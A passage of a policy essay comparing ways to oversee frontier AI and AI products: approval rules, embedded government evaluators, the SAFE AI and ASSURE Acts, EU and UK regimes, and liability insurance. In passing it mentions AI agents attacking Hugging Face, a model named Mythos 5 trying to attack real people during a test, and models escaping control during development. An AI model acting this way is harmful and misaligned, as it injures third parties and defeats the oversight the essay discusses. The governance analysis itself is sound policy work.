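If the assistant had needed the triage regulator's approval, the regulator would have had a reason to read the audit report and would probably have approved the assistant for adults only. The hospital might still have used it on children. Doctors in the United States may legally prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved, and an approval rule for AI could leave buyers similar freedom.

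Officials who approve products also have their own interests. An official who approves a harmful product may face a public inquiry, while one who delays a useful product rarely hears from the people it would have helped. This tends to make drug regulators cautious. Regulators of frontier AI may instead face pressure to approve, because politicians want their own country's companies to stay ahead.

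Staffing is another difficulty. The blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026 would require developers to have their models evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

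A power to block releases would have the same weakness if officials' silence counted as permission. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and officials can properly examine 12. The other eight would reach the public without proper examination, but with what looks like official approval. If silence counted as refusal, those eight would wait, and their developers would press officials to hurry. The second rule seems better for models that could do irreversible harm, provided that developers pay fees that fund enough examiners, as US drug companies have done since 1992. More staff would not solve everything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

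Approval at release can also come too late. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that a model might escape control or be stolen during development, yet outside evaluators often test only the finished model. For example, a rule that applied only to releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would come closer to that idea than Schiff's own bill. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, published an outline of the act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

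As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, and it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), companies would also face civil penalties for violations, and states could adopt stronger rules.

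The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately after Congress passed the bill, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would probably lack the evaluators needed to identify one.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack it. This rule would settle who owes compensation, but not who is to blame. It might not help the family in the triage case, because a bad recommendation to a hospital may not count as an action against a third party, and the assistant may not be a frontier model.

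California may act sooner than Congress. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, which would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The bill would strengthen SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents. According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), it is unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack.

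The new bill would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would have to admit evaluators assigned by the state, so they could not pick lenient ones. The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

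In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports the bill, though he expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He notes that it would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and that California's attorney general is a co-sponsor. The legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

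### What resident inspectors have done elsewhere

An evaluator who is always present can see things that a visitor would miss. Suppose a company switches off an important safeguard for two weeks, and an inspector makes one unannounced week-long visit each 13-week quarter. The visit has about a 23% chance (3/13) of overlapping with the lapse. If the company knows the date in advance, it can avoid any overlap. A resident evaluator could notice the lapse on the day it began and ask the engineers why the safeguard was off.

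Embedded evaluators may come to see things as the company does. They eat lunch with its staff, depend on them for explanations, and may hope to work there. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision of banks. Some of its examiners worked on the banks' premises. Beim's 2009 report found that supervisors were too deferential, and one employee told him of seeing "capture" set in within three weeks.

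The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They are government employees with access to nearly the whole plant, and the commission normally moves them after seven years at most. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Residents had been on site throughout, and there had been signs of a leak for years. The commission's headquarters had also let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection. The commission's inspector general later concluded that headquarters did so largely to spare the owner the cost, which suggests that officials who work far from a plant can also share a company's outlook.

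A resident evaluator can report a much smaller share of the lapses they notice than a visiting inspector does and still be more useful. If a visitor notices 23% of serious lapses and reports 95% of those, the government learns of 22% of all serious lapses. If a resident notices 80% and reports only 30% of those, the government learns of 24%. This comparison leaves out the reassurance people may take from a resident's silence. The developer could tell a court that the government's own evaluator watched the work every day and raised no objection, so the law should state that an evaluator's silence is not approval.

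Giving evaluators constant access seems worth the risk at the few developers whose models could do irreversible harm. The state should employ these evaluators or pay them from a common fund, and bar them from joining the company for some time after they leave. Seven years is probably too long a posting in a field that changes this quickly, but a few months would be too short to learn how the company works. A second team, based elsewhere, could recheck the evaluators' work to find what they had missed or failed to raise.

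Somebody also has to act on what embedded evaluators find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them. An evaluator's warning should therefore require a prompt written answer, just as an IVO's should.

### The European Union

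The EU's AI Act requires outside checks for only some high-risk systems. Most providers (roughly, developers) of the high-risk systems it lists, such as hiring tools, assess their own systems. They check the system against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration and may then sell it. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can do the same if they fully apply recognised technical standards. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require a notified body as well. The triage assistant would probably need one, because EU law usually treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device of at least moderate risk.

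The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, and the check can be shallow. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the rules at the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the products themselves, though they had to act on signs that a device might not meet the requirements.

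The Act also requires deployers to follow a high-risk system's instructions for use. If the instructions limited the triage assistant to adults, a hospital that used it on children would break the law. But this duty does not apply yet, because EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

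The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act does not require anyone to approve a model before its release, but the Commission can require a provider to restrict or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

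A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives providers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The exception for failed searches could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the work. The Code makes outside testing more common but not much more independent, because the developer still chooses the evaluator.

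Injured people gain more from a separate law. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product-liability directive that treats software as a product. People injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers only products that go on the market after that date. It could give the child's parents a better way to obtain the triage audit report than anything in the AI Act.

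### Testing without power in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, has tested many frontier models before their release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the institute cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Developers may be more willing to show it their weak points because it cannot punish them. But if it found a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway, it could do little beyond telling ministers and, where its agreements allowed, the public.

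The institute answers to ministers and Parliament for its own conduct, including the safety of its tests. This safety became a concern in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test. A legal right of access would be a modest next step, but the power to stop a release would make the institute a regulator, and developers might then share less voluntarily.

### Insurers as checkers

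An IVO is paid whether or not its judgement is right. The AI Frontiers essay on conflicts of interest, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, instead proposes mandatory liability insurance for developers, so that whoever assesses the risk has capital at stake. An insurer would have to examine a developer to set the premium, and would pay the claims if it was too lenient.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. An insurer could similarly ask the hospital which patients the triage assistant would assess, look for evidence of how it performs on children, and charge much more or refuse cover if there was none. Hospitals make enough claims for an insurer to learn which precautions work.

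Liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes, so an insurer has little reason to examine the developer closely if injured people can rarely win in court. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm. It would also void contracts that force others to cover the developer's costs, ban forced arbitration, and give injured people six years from discovering an injury to sue. A law like this would give an insurer more to lose, although it would also make cover more expensive.

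The proposal works less well for catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for the worst of them. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and the yearly chance of one is 1%. A $50 million safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm each year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

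The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Each plant's owner must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a pool. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion, and Congress must decide what to do about any further losses. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, which would also give each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. But there are few of them, so the pool would be small unless each paid a great deal.

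Insurers also have very little data on AI catastrophes. If six developers each go three years without one, and all face the same yearly chance, those 18 developer-years rule out only a chance above about 15%, with 95% confidence. A fair price for $1 billion of cover would be $1 million a year at a 0.1% chance and $150 million at 15%, and competition would push insurers towards the lower figure. In 2026, new standard forms also let many US insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies, so a developer might not find cover at any price.

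Having capital at risk doesn't guarantee good judgement, either. Before 2008, the insurer AIG sold cheap protection against losses on mortgage securities. It misjudged the risk so badly that the US government committed about $182 billion to its rescue. Managers can also collect years of bonuses before a rare loss occurs. Compulsory insurance seems a good way to check products like the triage assistant and to pay the people they injure. For frontier models, it would be more useful alongside public oversight than in place of it.

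### How the schemes divide the duties

In this table, "**Nobody**" means that a scheme gives the duty or power to no one. "Existing law" means that injured people must rely on ordinary lawsuits, in which they may have to prove that someone was careless.

| Scheme | Who must make the system safe | Who must check | Who can demand access | Who can stop a release | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
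| Regulatory market | The developer, under its chosen regulator's rules | The licensed private regulator | The private regulator | The private regulator, if its rules provide for it | Existing law |
| Private governance | Developers that join | The private body they join | The private body, from members only | **Nobody** | Customers who misuse a model; otherwise existing law |
| Illinois law | The developer, under its own framework | An auditor the developer hires | The auditor | **Nobody** | Existing law |
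| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with no binding federal standard | Licensed IVOs, for the largest developers | The IVO | The Commerce Department | Existing law, with near-immunity for IVOs in the July version |
| White House accord | The developer, by a voluntary promise | An auditor the developer hires | **Nobody** | **Nobody** | Existing law |
| MONITOR Act | The developer | IVOs | IVOs, under the evaluation rules | The federal government, by refusing approval | Existing law |
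| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer, to government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The government evaluators | The Secretary of Commerce | The developer, for its models' unintended actions against third parties |
| ASSURE Act | The developer | The developer, with state-assigned evaluators inside the largest companies | The state-assigned evaluators | The Office of Emergency Services, in an emergency | Existing law |
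| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider | Usually the provider; for some systems, a notified body | National authorities, and the notified body if there is one | A notified body where the law requires one; otherwise **nobody** beforehand | The manufacturer, if the product is defective |
| EU, general-purpose models | The provider | The provider, with outside evaluators if it signed the Code | The AI Office | **Nobody** beforehand; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | The manufacturer, if the product is defective |
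| UK AI Security Institute | The developer, with no duty specific to frontier models | **Nobody**; testing is voluntary | **Nobody** | **Nobody** | Existing law |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer | **Nobody**, though the insurer has a financial reason to | The insurer, as a condition of cover | The insurer, by refusing cover | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer; **nobody** once its money runs out |
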